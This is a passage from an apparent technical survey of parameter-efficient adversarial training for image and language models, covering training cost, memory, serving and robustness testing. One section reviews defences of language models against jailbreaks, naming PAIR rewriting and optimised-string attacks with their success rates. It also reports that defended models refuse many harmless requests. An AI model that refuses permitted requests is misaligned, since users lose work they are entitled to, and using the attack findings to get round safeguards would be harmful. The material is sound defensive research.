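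| SNLI (33) | No | 72.48 | 25.51 | 29.69 | 42.46 | 32.88 | 30.20 |
| SNLI (33) | Yes | 72.74 | 34.68 | 33.64 | 43.37 | 36.59 | 71.03 |

The defence does not reduce clean accuracy and works well against triggers. Its other gains are less impressive because they often leave accuracy near the level of guessing. On SST-2, the defended model scores between 45% and 59% on the four attacks that alter the sentence itself, while a classifier that called every review positive would score about 50% under any attack. On SNLI, three of the four scores are within about three points of guessing.

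Yang and Liu also ran adversarial training on SST-2 with perturbed embeddings. Full fine-tuning reached 48.38% accuracy under PWWS and 33.44% under VIPER, while an adversarially trained prefix reached 30.53% and 8.18%. The prefix lost about 18 and 25 points, more than the 15 that the ADAPT prefixes lost on images. Adding the extra tuning to the adversarially trained prefix raised its accuracy to 57.55% and 43.60%, above that of the fully fine-tuned model. They also tried a loss that penalises changes in the prediction, similar to the one in ADAPT-KL, but accuracy on clean validation texts stayed at zero for at least the first 15 passes over the data.

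These scores may not hold against an attacker who knows about the extra tuning. In the study's worked examples, the defended model classified a sentence that had been altered to fool the original prefix. If the main tests worked this way too, they measured how well attacks transfer from an undefended model, as in the misleading ADAPT baselines. Yang and Liu also seem to have chosen the tuning settings separately for each attack. With fixed settings and a mixture of clean and TextBugger-altered reviews, the extra tuning raised the adversarially trained prefix from 60.65% to 69.71%, about five points less than with separate settings.

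Tuning during use also makes every prediction slower. Classifying the SST-2 test set took 1.0 GPU-minute instead of 0.3, and SNLI took 6.5 instead of 0.7. Each prediction depends on the other texts in the batch, because the method subtracts the batch's average activation before measuring the distance. Classifying one text at a time leaves no useful average to subtract, and accuracy under the trigger attack on SST-2 fell from 85.72% to 73.09%. Using a stored average from the training texts raised it to 87.92%, though accuracy under VIPER dropped by nearly four points.

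Batches are a practical problem for a service with many tasks. Each extra prefix belongs to one task, so requests for different tasks can't share it, and a service whose requests often switch between tasks will have mostly small batches. A customer's text may also get a different label depending on which other texts arrived with it, unless the service uses the stored average and tunes for one text at a time.

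### One adapter for each known attack

Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, move more of the work back to training. For each task, they train one adapter on clean texts and another on texts altered by each known attack. With a single known attack, the model that classifies a text has the weights

$$\theta=\theta_0+\beta\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}+(1-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{adv}}$$

where θ<sub>0</sub> is the shared backbone and each Δ is an adapter. The mixing weight β is different for every text. It comes from the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. If the clean adapter is about as certain as it was on a sample of 100 clean training texts, β is close to 1. If it is much less certain, the text is probably altered, and β falls. A similar score from the adversarial adapter is averaged in. With several known attacks, the method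 computes a mixture for each and averages the mixtures.

The next table shows results for RoBERTa, a pretrained text model, averaged over five classification tasks and four word-substitution attacks. The defender knew each attack in advance.

| Method | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on clean texts | 91.7% | 49.7% |
| Training on altered texts | 55.7% | 69.8% |
| One model trained on both | 89.8% | 65.6% |
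| Equal average of two full models | 77.1% | 59.8% |
| Equal average of two adapters | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| Adapters Mixup | 91.6% | 71.4% |

Averaging adapters works much better than averaging full models, presumably because models that differ only in their adapters still share most of their weights. But a fixed average gets worse as the number of adapters grows. When Nguyen and Le trained on three word-level attacks and tested on others, accuracy with an equal average fell to 76.4% on clean text and 59.8% under attack. Choosing each adapter's share separately for each text kept these figures at 91.6% and 69.1%.

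Covering m known attacks requires storing m + 1 adapters per task. Nguyen and Le describe the storage as roughly constant, which is fair only when the adapters are very small. Theirs have an internal width of 64 for RoBERTa and 256 for BERT, an older model of similar design. If they follow the original layout, with two modules in each of 12 layers, one adapter takes about 9.5 MB for RoBERTa and 38 MB for BERT. Covering all six attacks in the study would then take 67 MB per task for RoBERTa and 265 MB for BERT, the latter about 60% of a full copy. But a new attack needs only one more adapter, and the existing ones stay as they are.

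The model must run once with each adapter to find the mixing weights, then again with the mixture. To reduce this computation, Nguyen and Le suggest filtering the inputs and using the full procedure only for suspicious texts. In a trial in which 15% of the texts were altered, the full procedure was needed for at most about 30% of the inputs, but the filter missed a quarter of the altered texts and overall accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.6%.

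The entropy rule is vulnerable in the same way as the most-confident rule for image models that resist several kinds of perturbation. It relies on altered texts making the clean adapter uncertain, so an attacker could exploit this by finding edits that make the adapter confidently wrong. The published tests couldn't reveal this weakness because they used prepared sets of altered texts.

### Small datasets and noisy text

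Cohen and colleagues (*Findings of ACL 2026*) use adversarial training for a different purpose, to make small modules robust to typing errors and unfamiliar wording when there are few training examples. Their method, SDBN, uses the usual min-max objective but trains only the module. Its three versions differ in the set of perturbations.

The basic version applies the fast gradient sign method to the embeddings e of a batch instead of to pixels, with step size ε.

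SDBN-h adds character edits for part of each batch. It picks a type of edit at random, such as deleting a letter, and lists every sentence z that one such edit can produce from the original x. Then it trains on

$$z^{*}=\arg\max_{z}\ \left\langle \nabla_e L,\ E(z)-E(x)\right\rangle$$

where E gives a sentence's embeddings. The formula estimates how much each edit would raise the loss from a gradient already computed, which avoids running the model on every candidate. The estimate is least reliable for the edits that matter most, because a gradient describes small movements and these edits cause large ones. SDBN-p, meant for tasks in which the model writes an answer, avoids this problem. A large language model writes several noisy variants of each example in advance, and training computes the actual loss on each and uses the worst.

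The character version, SDBN-h, helps with character noise. Cohen and colleagues trained LoRA modules for the text model DeBERTa-v3 on 1,000 examples from BLESS, a dataset about how pairs of words are related. SDBN-h raised accuracy from 60.67% to 65.14% when a letter was missing and from 56.82% to 62.80% when two letters were swapped. The basic version, which perturbs embeddings instead of editing characters, gained less than half a percentage point in either case.

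The study claims that adversarial training helps small modules far more than it helps full fine-tuning. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on a small part of Banking77, a collection of customers' questions to a bank.

| Trained part | Clean | Word replaced | Word deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| Biases | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
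| Adapter | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| Full model | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small module focuses the adversarial signal, while a full model overfits to it. But the reported gains don't show that a module ends up more accurate than a full copy, because a module that starts with much lower accuracy has more room to improve. LoRA often starts this way on small datasets. In their tests with BERT, ordinary LoRA reached 36.29% accuracy with 5% of the Banking77 data, and SDBN raised this to 43.30%. With all the data, the two scored 91.56% and 91.77%.

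The largest gain in the table is on clean text, which also suggests that SDBN mainly helped an undertrained module learn the task. If so, a better learning rate or longer ordinary training might have closed much of the gap. The perturbation size also needs careful tuning. With LoRA on 1,000 Banking77 examples, accuracy was 72.86% at ε = 0.0001, 63.03% at ε = 0.001 and 4.41% at ε = 0.01.

On questions about short passages, SDBN-p raised the share of exactly correct answers given by Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, from 47.44% to 69.04% when the text contained keyboard errors and from 58.00% to 72.84% when it was clean. Some of this gain may come from the extra training text written by GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. Training on a randomly chosen variant would separate this effect from the effect of choosing the worst variant, but the study reports no such run.

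All these tests used random noise rather than edits chosen to do the most harm. The results are relevant to an operator whose customers make typing mistakes, but of little use to one with hostile users. SDBN adds nothing to the stored module, however, so trying it requires only training time.

### General-purpose language models

One copy of a general-purpose language model can translate, summarise and answer questions according to its instructions, so the operator can run adversarial training once for all these tasks. The aim is usually to make the model refuse harmful requests even when an attacker has disguised them. The number of copies grows again when customers or product teams fine-tune their own versions.

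Early adversarial training of this kind took a lot of computation. R2D2 added a string of tokens to each harmful request and searched for the string most likely to produce a harmful answer, which took about 2,570 passes through the model for each example. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings, which took 20 passes. They also trained only LoRA modules on all the linear layers and compressed the frozen weights to 4 bits each.

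For a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ, their method CAT minimises

$$-\log p(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p(y'\mid x')$$

where δ is the perturbation that makes ŷ most likely. The first two terms favour the refusal over the harmful answer. The last uses ordinary requests x′ with good answers y′, because without it the model may learn to refuse everything. A variant, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests and instead discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour.

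Training on perturbed embeddings protected against attacks made in real text. After CAPO, none of the three main attacks succeeded against Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights. The same fine-tuning without perturbations brought no gain in a test on another model, Gemma. However, the tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate of the attacks on Phi-3-mini could still be about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and under text attacks, but the stated significance level implies that they calculated it from only about four models.

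Later tests were less favourable. *MixAT* (2025) counts a request as broken if any of several attacks succeeds, which is closer to what a determined attacker would achieve. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. The PAIR attack uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answers.

| Defence | PAIR succeeds | Optimised string succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
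|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| MixAT | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

CAT resists the optimised strings well but not rewritten requests. Xhonneux and colleagues had measured PAIR's success rate at 10% against CAT and 40% against R2D2 on the same model, so the two studies disagree about which defence resists PAIR better. An operator would need to repeat the test before relying on either ranking.

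MixAT combines the two ways of making adversarial examples for text. It rewrites the harmful request to be more persuasive, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. Training therefore covers inputs close to real attacks as well as inputs close to plain requests. The improvement on Zephyr is large, but the model still refuses a quarter of the harmless requests in the last column. Llama 3-8B trained with MixAT refuses 60% of them, compared with 2% for the undefended model.

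The smallest modules again did poorly. *MixAT* includes two defences that train only a fixed prompt, which would take up almost no space. On Llama 3-8B with no defence, at least one attack succeeded for 90% of the requests. This rose to 100% with one of the prompts and fell to 72.5% with the published version of the other.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain why training on perturbed embeddings helps against attacks made in text. It studies a simplified transformer that learns from examples in its input. Training perturbs the embeddings of those examples, while the attacker later alters the last few examples themselves. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the analysis led to an extra loss term that improves this kind of training. The simplified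 transformer uses linear attention, like Kumano's, so the theory may not explain much about a chat model's refusals.

### When a customer adds a module

Suppose that an operator has made a language model robust with one low-rank module, and a customer then trains another for its own product. Each weight matrix becomes

$$W+B_sA_s+B_tA_t$$

where s marks the shared safety module and t the customer's. Storage would be no obstacle. At rank 16, a module for every linear layer of Llama 2-7B has about 40 million values, or 80 MB at 16 bits each. A hundred customers would need about 8 GB plus the 13.5 GB backbone, compared with 1.3 TB for separate copies.

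The safety module was trained without the customer's module in place. The experiments above can't show whether the model would stay robust once the customer's module is added, because they all tested the adversarially trained model with nothing added afterwards.

The closest evidence in the earlier sections comes from images, and it is discouraging. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned a robust backbone on unaltered photographs, LoRA and prompt tuning destroyed most of its robustness, and only training the head alone preserved it. A customer's module could similarly weaken a language model's refusal of dangerous requests, even if the customer trains it only on harmless text such as insurance letters. The size of the loss may differ, though, because refusing a request is a different behaviour from classifying a photograph.

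An operator who controls the fine-tuning could add the CAT loss to each customer's training, so that the customer's module learns its task and preserves the model's refusals. This would take more computation but no more storage. An operator who lets customers train modules elsewhere can only test what they upload. In either case, the attack has to be run on the model with both modules in place. Comparing its success before and after adding the customer's module would show how much robustness that module removed. Including a few customers whose data is entirely harmless would show whether ordinary fine-tuning alone reduces robustness.

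## Training time, memory and serving speed

A FullLoRA module is about a twentieth the size of a full ViT-B copy, but training it takes three-quarters as long as training the full copy. "Parameter-efficient" refers only to the number of trained values. Training time depends mainly on the attack, and training memory mainly on the intermediate values the network computes for each batch. Serving speed depends largely on whether requests for different tasks can pass through the backbone together.

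### What one training step computes

*LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (Ko, 2025) counts three large matrix products per layer in ordinary fine-tuning. The forward pass multiplies the layer's input by its weight matrix W. The backward pass uses one product to send the gradient to the layer below and another to find the gradient of W. LoRA freezes W, so it replaces this last product with a few small ones for its thin matrices, which in theory saves a third of the work.

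An attack changes the count. Each of its steps takes a forward and a backward product in every layer, whether or not the layer is frozen. With a ten-step attack followed by one weight update, the number of large products per layer is

$$\text{full: }10\times 2+3=23,\qquad \text{module: }10\times 2+2=22$$

The saving falls from a third to about 4%, while the module's own small products are needed in all eleven passes.

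Other ways of shortening ordinary fine-tuning lose most of their value in adversarial training for the same reason. Ko fine-tuned Llama 2-7B by updating only selected columns of the weight matrices in the top three-quarters of the layers. This took 5.3 hours, compared with 7.3 for LoRA, and gave nearly the same score on a general-knowledge test. Part of the saving came from stopping the backward pass before it reached the lowest layers. Attacking an image requires gradients at the pixels, so the backward pass could stop early only in the weight update that follows the attack. Training just the classification head has the same limitation if its training images are attacked.

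### Two conflicting measurements

Two groups timed adversarial training of ViT-B on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes over the data. Yuan and colleagues used one RTX 3090 graphics card, and Wang and colleagues used one RTX 4090.

| Trained part | RTX 3090 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 11.17 hours | 4.86 hours |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 8.10 hours | 7.08 hours |
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 8.38 hours | – |
| Patch embedding only | 7.42 hours | – |
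| Sparse update (SAFT) | – | 4.84 hours |

LoRA took 27% less time than full fine-tuning in one study and 46% more in the other. Wang and colleagues extrapolated their training hours from the time per step. Image size probably doesn't explain the difference, because both studies cut 32-by-32 images into 64 patches.

A more likely cause is how the attack code computes gradients. If it also computes the gradient of every trainable weight during the attack and then discards it, full fine-tuning needs 33 large matrix products per layer instead of 23. Training a module still needs about 22, or two-thirds as many. In the FullLoRA study, training the patch embedding alone took 66% of the time of full fine-tuning, which is very close to that ratio. FullLoRA took between 72% and 75% on all five datasets and all three transformers. Neither study describes this detail of its code, so the explanation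 is an inference. A short test could check it by timing full fine-tuning again with code that computes only the pixel gradients during the attack.

If the explanation is right, the correction would cut full fine-tuning time from 11.17 hours to about 7.8, less than either LoRA or FullLoRA took. The earlier estimate that a robust backbone makes up for its training time after about 300 tasks would then no longer hold, because it assumed that FullLoRA saves 2.8 hours per task.

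The measurements on the RTX 4090 fit what others have found for language models. Ko timed one forward and one backward pass on an A100 with short inputs. LoRA took 47% longer than full fine-tuning on GPT-2 medium, and 26% longer on a version with 1.5 billion weights. Ko's explanation is that a GPU works best on one large operation at a time, whereas LoRA's small products must run in sequence and leave much of the processor idle. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that LoRA trained about 15% more slowly on eight H100 GPUs. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the overhead is most noticeable on a single GPU, and both ViT-B studies used one.

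The choice of card may have widened the gap. Full fine-tuning ran 2.3 times faster on the RTX 4090 than on the RTX 3090, while LoRA ran only 1.14 times faster. The 4090 does arithmetic more than twice as fast as the 3090 but moves data to and from its memory only slightly faster. LoRA's small matrix products benefit less because their speed depends more on moving data and on the delay before each operation starts.

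LoRA's speed also depends on its implementation. In *Run LoRA Run*, Cherniuk, Mikhalev and Oseledets (2023) made training up to 28% faster by choosing the order of the matrix products to suit each layer's size.

Merging the LoRA module into the backbone during the attack could speed up adversarial training, though neither ViT-B study mentions this. The module stays fixed during the ten attack steps, so the program could add BA to W once, attack the merged network, and separate the two again for the weight update. Ten of the eleven passes would then run at the speed of the plain backbone. At rank 32, computing BA takes about 0.4% as much arithmetic as multiplying W by the 8,320 vectors in a batch of 128 small images. This works for plain LoRA but not for FullLoRA, whose extra normalisation prevents merging.

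A smaller module doesn't train much faster. Reducing FullLoRA's rank from 64 to 8 cut the number of trained parameters by 87% but the training time by only 10%, from 8.72 to 7.87 hours. UniPELT, which trains several kinds of module together, took 13.11 hours, longer than training the full model.

Lv and colleagues claim that HyperAT also saves time in another way, by training modules for four adversarial losses in the 40 passes that one loss would normally take. The losses share those passes, so this saves time only for someone who would otherwise have trained with all four.

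### Single-step attacks and their sudden failure

The attack accounts for 20 of the 23 large products, so reducing its computation saves far more than shrinking the module. The fast gradient sign method replaces the ten attack steps with one, which leaves full fine-tuning with five large products per layer, a reduction of nearly 80%.

Training with a single-step attack risks catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) reports that within a few passes over the data, robust accuracy against multi-step attacks such as PGD drops to zero. Accuracy against the single-step attack rises rapidly at the same time, so testing only with that attack would show an improvement.

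A single-step attack assumes that the loss keeps rising in the direction of the gradient. But a model can learn a loss surface that peaks partway along the step and falls again by the end. The attack then overshoots the peak, and the model isn't trained on the worse inputs in between. PGD finds those inputs by taking shorter steps.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early sign of this collapse. Before it happens, the attack, which is meant to raise the loss, starts to lower it on a few images. The proposed remedy penalises changes in these abnormal examples and adds negligible computation. Counting the examples also takes almost no extra computation, because a training step already computes the loss before and after the attack.

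Other remedies start the attack from a random point, adjust its step size or smooth the gradients. None removes the need to test the model with a multi-step attack after each pass over the data and keep the last version that withstood it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this sudden collapse from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images declines gradually. Early stopping helps with both, but testing only every ten passes could detect a sudden collapse much too late.

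It isn't clear whether small modules are more or less prone to the collapse. Yuan and colleagues and Lv and colleagues both trained with ten-step attacks, so we can't tell from their results.

Two older methods save time by reusing gradients. As Wang and colleagues summarise them, FreeAT computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in the same backward pass, and YOPO approximates most attack steps using only the first layer. Both still update every weight, so neither saves storage unless combined with a parameter-efficient module.

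### Dropping image patches

A vision transformer's computation grows with the number of patches, and the attention part grows with the square of that number. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) therefore drops some of the patches during training. Dropping them at random made training faster and more stable but lowered the final robustness. The paper's method, AGAT, uses the model's attention to choose which patches to drop, and mostly discards background.

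Yuan and colleagues combined AGAT with FullLoRA on the RTX 3090. These are their CIFAR-10 results.

| Training | Hours | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 11.17 | 82.83% | 48.26% |
| FullLoRA | 8.38 | 87.12% | 46.94% |
| Full model with AGAT | 5.76 | 87.42% | 42.86% |
| FullLoRA with AGAT | 3.93 | 89.47% | 41.03% |

AGAT cuts the time for either kind of training by about half, but lowers robust accuracy by five to six points. Clean accuracy also rises, which may mean the training attack was weaker, since it gets no gradient from a patch the model has dropped. At under four hours per task, the combination suits an operator who has hundreds of tasks and can accept 41% robust accuracy. An operator with only a few tasks has little reason to give up seven points to save seven hours per task.

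### Attacking the features instead of the pixels

In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) freeze the backbone and train a small adapter inside it. They shorten every attack step by starting it partway through the network.

1. Run a batch of images through the lower layers once and keep the resulting features.
2. Perturb these features for ten steps, using gradients that pass only through the layers above.
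3. Send the clean and perturbed features to the adapter, which separates each into a robust and a non-robust part.
4. Train the adapter to classify correctly from the robust part, and to keep that part close to its clean version and far from the non-robust parts.

After training, the operator keeps only the half of the adapter that extracts the robust part. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, perturbing the features after the third stage took 0.444 seconds per batch, compared with 1.862 seconds for standard adversarial training. Wu and colleagues report that this was also about 20% faster than training with a single-step attack on pixels.

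The saving comes with a loss of strength. The next table shows the results of perturbing different levels of the network by the same relative amount. The attacker in the PGD test knew the backbone but not the adapter.

| What the training attack perturbs | Seconds per batch | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1.187 | 94.3% | 97.6% |
| Features after stage 1 | 1.184 | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| Features after stage 2 | 0.745 | 92.6% | 71.2% |
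| Features after stage 3 | 0.444 | 94.1% | 39.5% |

Adjusting the size of the perturbation for the third stage brought the last figure back up to about 93%.

But these scores depend on the attacker not having the adapter. In the first two rows, the model is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack works. The likely explanation is that attacks on one fixed backbone leave a recognisable trace that the adapter has learned to detect. When the attacker also had the adapter, accuracy under AutoAttack on the ordinary backbone was 2.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest encrypting the adapter, but the defence would then depend on everyone who handles the adapter keeping it secret.

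With an adversarially trained backbone, the adapter raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.4% to 51.6%, but lowered it under PGD from 56.0% to 53.6%. So nearly all the robustness comes from the backbone. The backbone and the adapter were trained on the same dataset, so these results don't show whether the method can adapt a robust backbone to a new task. Attacking features is a promising way to save time, but it hasn't yet replaced attacking pixels.

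### What fills the memory during training

A training run keeps the weights, their gradients, the optimiser's running averages and the activations in the accelerator's memory. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Gradient descent with momentum stores one extra number per weight, and the widely used Adam stores two. Activations are the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass.

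Wang and colleagues measured the peak memory for ViT-B on CIFAR-10. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.)

| Method | Peak memory | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.55 GiB | – |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 6.13 GiB | 6% |
| SAFT | 5.58 GiB | 15% |

The memory savings are small because a module only reduces the memory for gradients and momentum, which is a small share of the total. ViT-B's weights take 0.32 GiB, so the weights, gradients and momentum together take about 0.95 GiB. Most of the remaining 5.6 GiB must be activations. LoRA doesn't remove them, because the backward pass still goes through every layer, and computing the gradient of LoRA's matrix A requires the layer's saved input.

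Freezing the backbone in LoRA should save nearly 0.6 GiB of gradients and momentum, but the measured saving was 0.42 GiB, so LoRA's extra branch seems to use considerable memory of its own. SAFT saved 0.97 GiB, which is more than the 0.61 GiB that the gradients and momentum of the unselected weights would occupy. Part of that saving presumably comes from avoiding temporary copies that the software makes during full fine-tuning.

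The attack adds almost nothing to peak memory use. The software can discard each attack step's activations before starting the next, so ten steps take ten times as long as one but need no more memory.

For a model of this size, a smaller batch saves far more memory than a module does. Processing each batch in two halves and adding up the gradients would free roughly 2.8 GiB without changing the weight update, if the attack treats each image separately. Gradient checkpointing also saves memory by storing only some of the activations and recomputing the others when the backward pass needs them. This makes training slower, and adversarial training requires the recomputation in every attack step as well as in the weight update.

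Modules save more memory on larger models, whose weights take up a greater share of it. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports about 40% lower peak memory for language models with small batches. Wang and colleagues calculate that full adversarial fine-tuning of a vision model with 5.9 billion weights would need 87.9 GiB under Adam before counting activations, while SAFT would need 45.6 GiB. Full fine-tuning would therefore not fit on an 80 GB card, but SAFT might.

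LoRA would probably use less memory than SAFT at that size. SAFT computes a gradient for every weight before discarding most of the gradients, and these account for about 22 GiB of its total. LoRA never computes those gradients, so it would need little more than the 22 GiB for the weights. SAFT used less memory than LoRA on ViT-B, but that ranking should not guide the choice for a model with billions of weights.

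### Merging a module, and switching between tasks

After training, the fastest way to serve a single task is to merge its module into the backbone. Plain LoRA and SAFT both allow this, and the merged network runs at the backbone's usual speed.

Some modules can't be merged:

- *FullLoRA* has the extra normalisation described earlier.
- *Prefixes* have no matrix to merge into, but they are cheap to run. On a ViT-B with 196 patches, 24 extra vectors per layer add about half a per cent to the arithmetic.
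- *The Robustness Feature Adapter* is an extra stage with a nonlinear function inside. It adds about 8% to the arithmetic of a vision transformer the size of ViT-B.

Text prompts for CLIP need no merging, because the operator can encode the class descriptions once and store the result as a head.

Leaving a low-rank module unmerged adds only about 5% to the arithmetic on ViT-B, but it can increase running time by much more. Ko measured forward passes that took 37% to 77% longer with LoRA. Those measurements came from training runs with a batch size of four texts, so the slowdown may be smaller on a busy server that processes larger batches. Yuan and colleagues call FullLoRA's overhead negligible but publish no serving times.

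Merging a module into ViT-B means reading and rewriting the model's 344 MB of weights, which takes under a millisecond on a card that moves a terabyte per second. Llama 2-7B would take about 27 milliseconds. To switch tasks, the program can subtract the old module and add the new one, but rounding errors build up over many switches. Keeping a clean copy of the backbone avoids this but doubles the backbone's memory use.

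The greater drawback of merging is that the merged network can serve only one task at a time. If 32 requests arrive for 32 different tasks, the server has to merge 32 times and run 32 separate passes, although the GPU could have processed all the requests together in little more time than one. Merging therefore suits a service that receives long runs of requests for the same task, such as the hospital that changes classifiers once a day, but not one whose customers' requests alternate between tasks.

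### Serving many modules in one batch

A server can instead leave every module separate and share only the work on the backbone. If request i belongs to task t(i), each layer computes

$$y_i=Wx_i+B_{t(i)}A_{t(i)}x_i$$

The first term uses the same matrix for every request, so the GPU computes it for the whole batch in one large product. Only the second term differs between tasks, and it is small. The difficulty is computing many small products with different matrices in parallel.

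*Punica* (2023) introduced a GPU routine that groups requests by module and computes all the groups in a single operation. It reported 12 times the throughput of existing language-model servers when many LoRA modules shared one backbone, with about 2 milliseconds of extra delay per generated token. *S-LoRA* (2023) keeps all modules in main memory and copies only those in use to the GPU. It reported up to four times the throughput of existing software and could serve thousands of modules from one machine. Open-source serving software such as vLLM has since added support for several LoRA modules on one backbone.

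These gains would probably be smaller for image classifiers. A language model generates one token at a time and has to read all its weights for each, so a single request leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle. Batching requests puts those units to use. A vision transformer processes all the patches of an image at once, so even a small batch keeps the GPU fairly busy.

Robust modules of an unusual form don't all fit these systems equally well.

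| Module | Can be merged | Can share a batch with other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | Yes | Yes, with existing software |
| FullLoRA | No | Yes, after a small change to the software |
| SAFT | Yes | Only with slow, irregular operations |
| Prefix | No | Yes, with separate keys and values for each request |
| Robustness Feature Adapter | No | Yes, with purpose-built code |

FullLoRA fits better than its extra normalisation suggests. Write n for the input after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The module's output is then

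$$BA(\alpha\odot n+\beta)=\left(BA\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)\right)n+BA\beta$$

The operator can absorb the scale α into A and compute the last term, a fixed vector, in advance. This leaves a plain LoRA module that receives n instead of x. Because n involves no trained values, it is calculated the same way for every task. The serving software has to normalise the input to each module and add one stored vector per task.

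Requests with different prefixes are also easy to batch together. Language-model servers already keep separate keys and values for each request, and a prefix can go in front of them as if it were earlier text. Each image in a batch can likewise carry its own task's prefix. The ADAPT prefix module also includes a retrained patch embedding, which has to run separately for each task but accounts for less than 1% of ViT-B's arithmetic.

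SAFT is the hardest to batch because its changed weights are scattered through the large matrices, and GPUs process scattered values slowly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern speeds up neither the forward nor the backward pass, and they suggest selecting whole rows or attention heads instead. A changed row affects only one of a layer's outputs, so the server could compute the shared product for all requests and then replace a few outputs for each task. Until someone shows that a model stays robust with this kind of selection, SAFT is better suited to long runs of requests for the same task, and low-rank modules are the better choice when requests for different tasks are mixed.

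## Testing whether a small module is as robust as a full copy

A small module is easier to store and serve than a full copy, but it is only useful if it withstands the same attacks. The test below starts with the checks that need the least compute, so an evaluator can stop at the first failure.

### The procedure

1. Fix the perturbation limit before training anything, and use the same limit for the module and the full copy. For most of the image work it is 8/255, measured on the original pixel range. Many models divide their inputs by a standard deviation of about 0.25, and software that applies the limit after this rescaling allows only a quarter of the intended change. To catch such mistakes, raise the limit to half the pixel range. The attacker can then turn every image plain grey, so accuracy well above guessing means that the attack is broken.
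2. Attack the complete model, with the module and head attached. Then repeat the attack with gradients that ignore the module. If accuracy is high only in the second case, the module has no real robustness, as happened with the prefixes in the ADAPT experiment.
3. Compare one large attack step with 10, 20 and 100 small ones. Accuracy should fall as the steps increase and then level off. If the single step does the most damage, suspect gradient masking. If accuracy is still falling at 100 steps, the score is too high.
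4. Run AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. It should score slightly below a strong PGD or CW attack. A higher score means that one of the tests is set up wrongly or AutoAttack is running too weakly. A much lower score points to gradient masking or to a different perturbation limit.
5. Run a black-box attack that queries the model and uses only its answers. It has less information than a gradient attack, so it should do less damage. If it does more, the gradients are misleading.
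6. Train a full copy from the same backbone on the same images, and search for its learning rate as carefully as for the module's. The baseline fails if it falls well short of published results for the same setup, or if its best learning rate is at the edge of the range searched.
7. Repeat the whole test on a task unlike the pretraining data, such as X-rays for a backbone pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The module fails if it falls further behind the full copy than the operator can accept.

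The number of attack steps matters more for some models than for others. When Yuan and colleagues increased the steps from 20 to 100 on CIFAR-10, FullLoRA's accuracy fell only from 51.50% to 51.04%. The accuracy of a model with only its patch embedding retrained fell from 19.91% to 17.72%, so the 20-step attack had overstated its robustness.

The black-box step requires an attack that queries the model under test. Eskandar and colleagues ran two black-box attacks on ViT-B. RayS searches for a perturbation using only the predicted label. AdaEA computes perturbations on several ordinary models and tries them on the target. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10.

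| Model | RayS | AdaEA |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix, standard adversarial training | 5.06% | 66.55% |
| Prefix, TRADES | 11.71% | 66.27% |
| Prefix, ADAPT-CE | 43.05% | 58.21% |
| Prefix, ADAPT-KL | 40.09% | 52.06% |
| Full fine-tuning, TRADES | 56.78% | 61.73% |

Under the AdaEA attack, the two worthless prefixes appear more robust than the full copy. They were trained on perturbations from an ordinary model's gradients, and AdaEA uses the same kind of perturbation. The RayS attack, which uses no gradients, immediately shows that they are not robust.

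AutoAttack can also give unreliable results. In the same study, a prefix trained with the MART loss scored 12.1% under PGD, 9.62% under CW and 15.25% under AutoAttack, which is implausible because AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack.

### Four baselines for the same model

Four studies ran standard adversarial training on every weight of a ViT-B for CIFAR-10. The resulting models' scores under AutoAttack range from 34.77% to 48.55%, a spread of nearly 14 points. By comparison, HyperAT's claimed gain over its own full-model baseline is 1.7 points, and SAFT's is 0.45.

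| | Eskandar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Lv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 34.77% | 41.16% | 48.26% | 48.55% |
| CW | 46.67% | 44.57% | 50.26% | 49.51% |
| PGD | 53.41% (10 steps) | 43.60% (20 steps) | 52.85% (20 steps) | 50.25% (20 steps) |
| Clean | 82.42% | 85.04% | 82.83% | 87.22% |
| Pretraining | Not stated | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-1K | Not stated |
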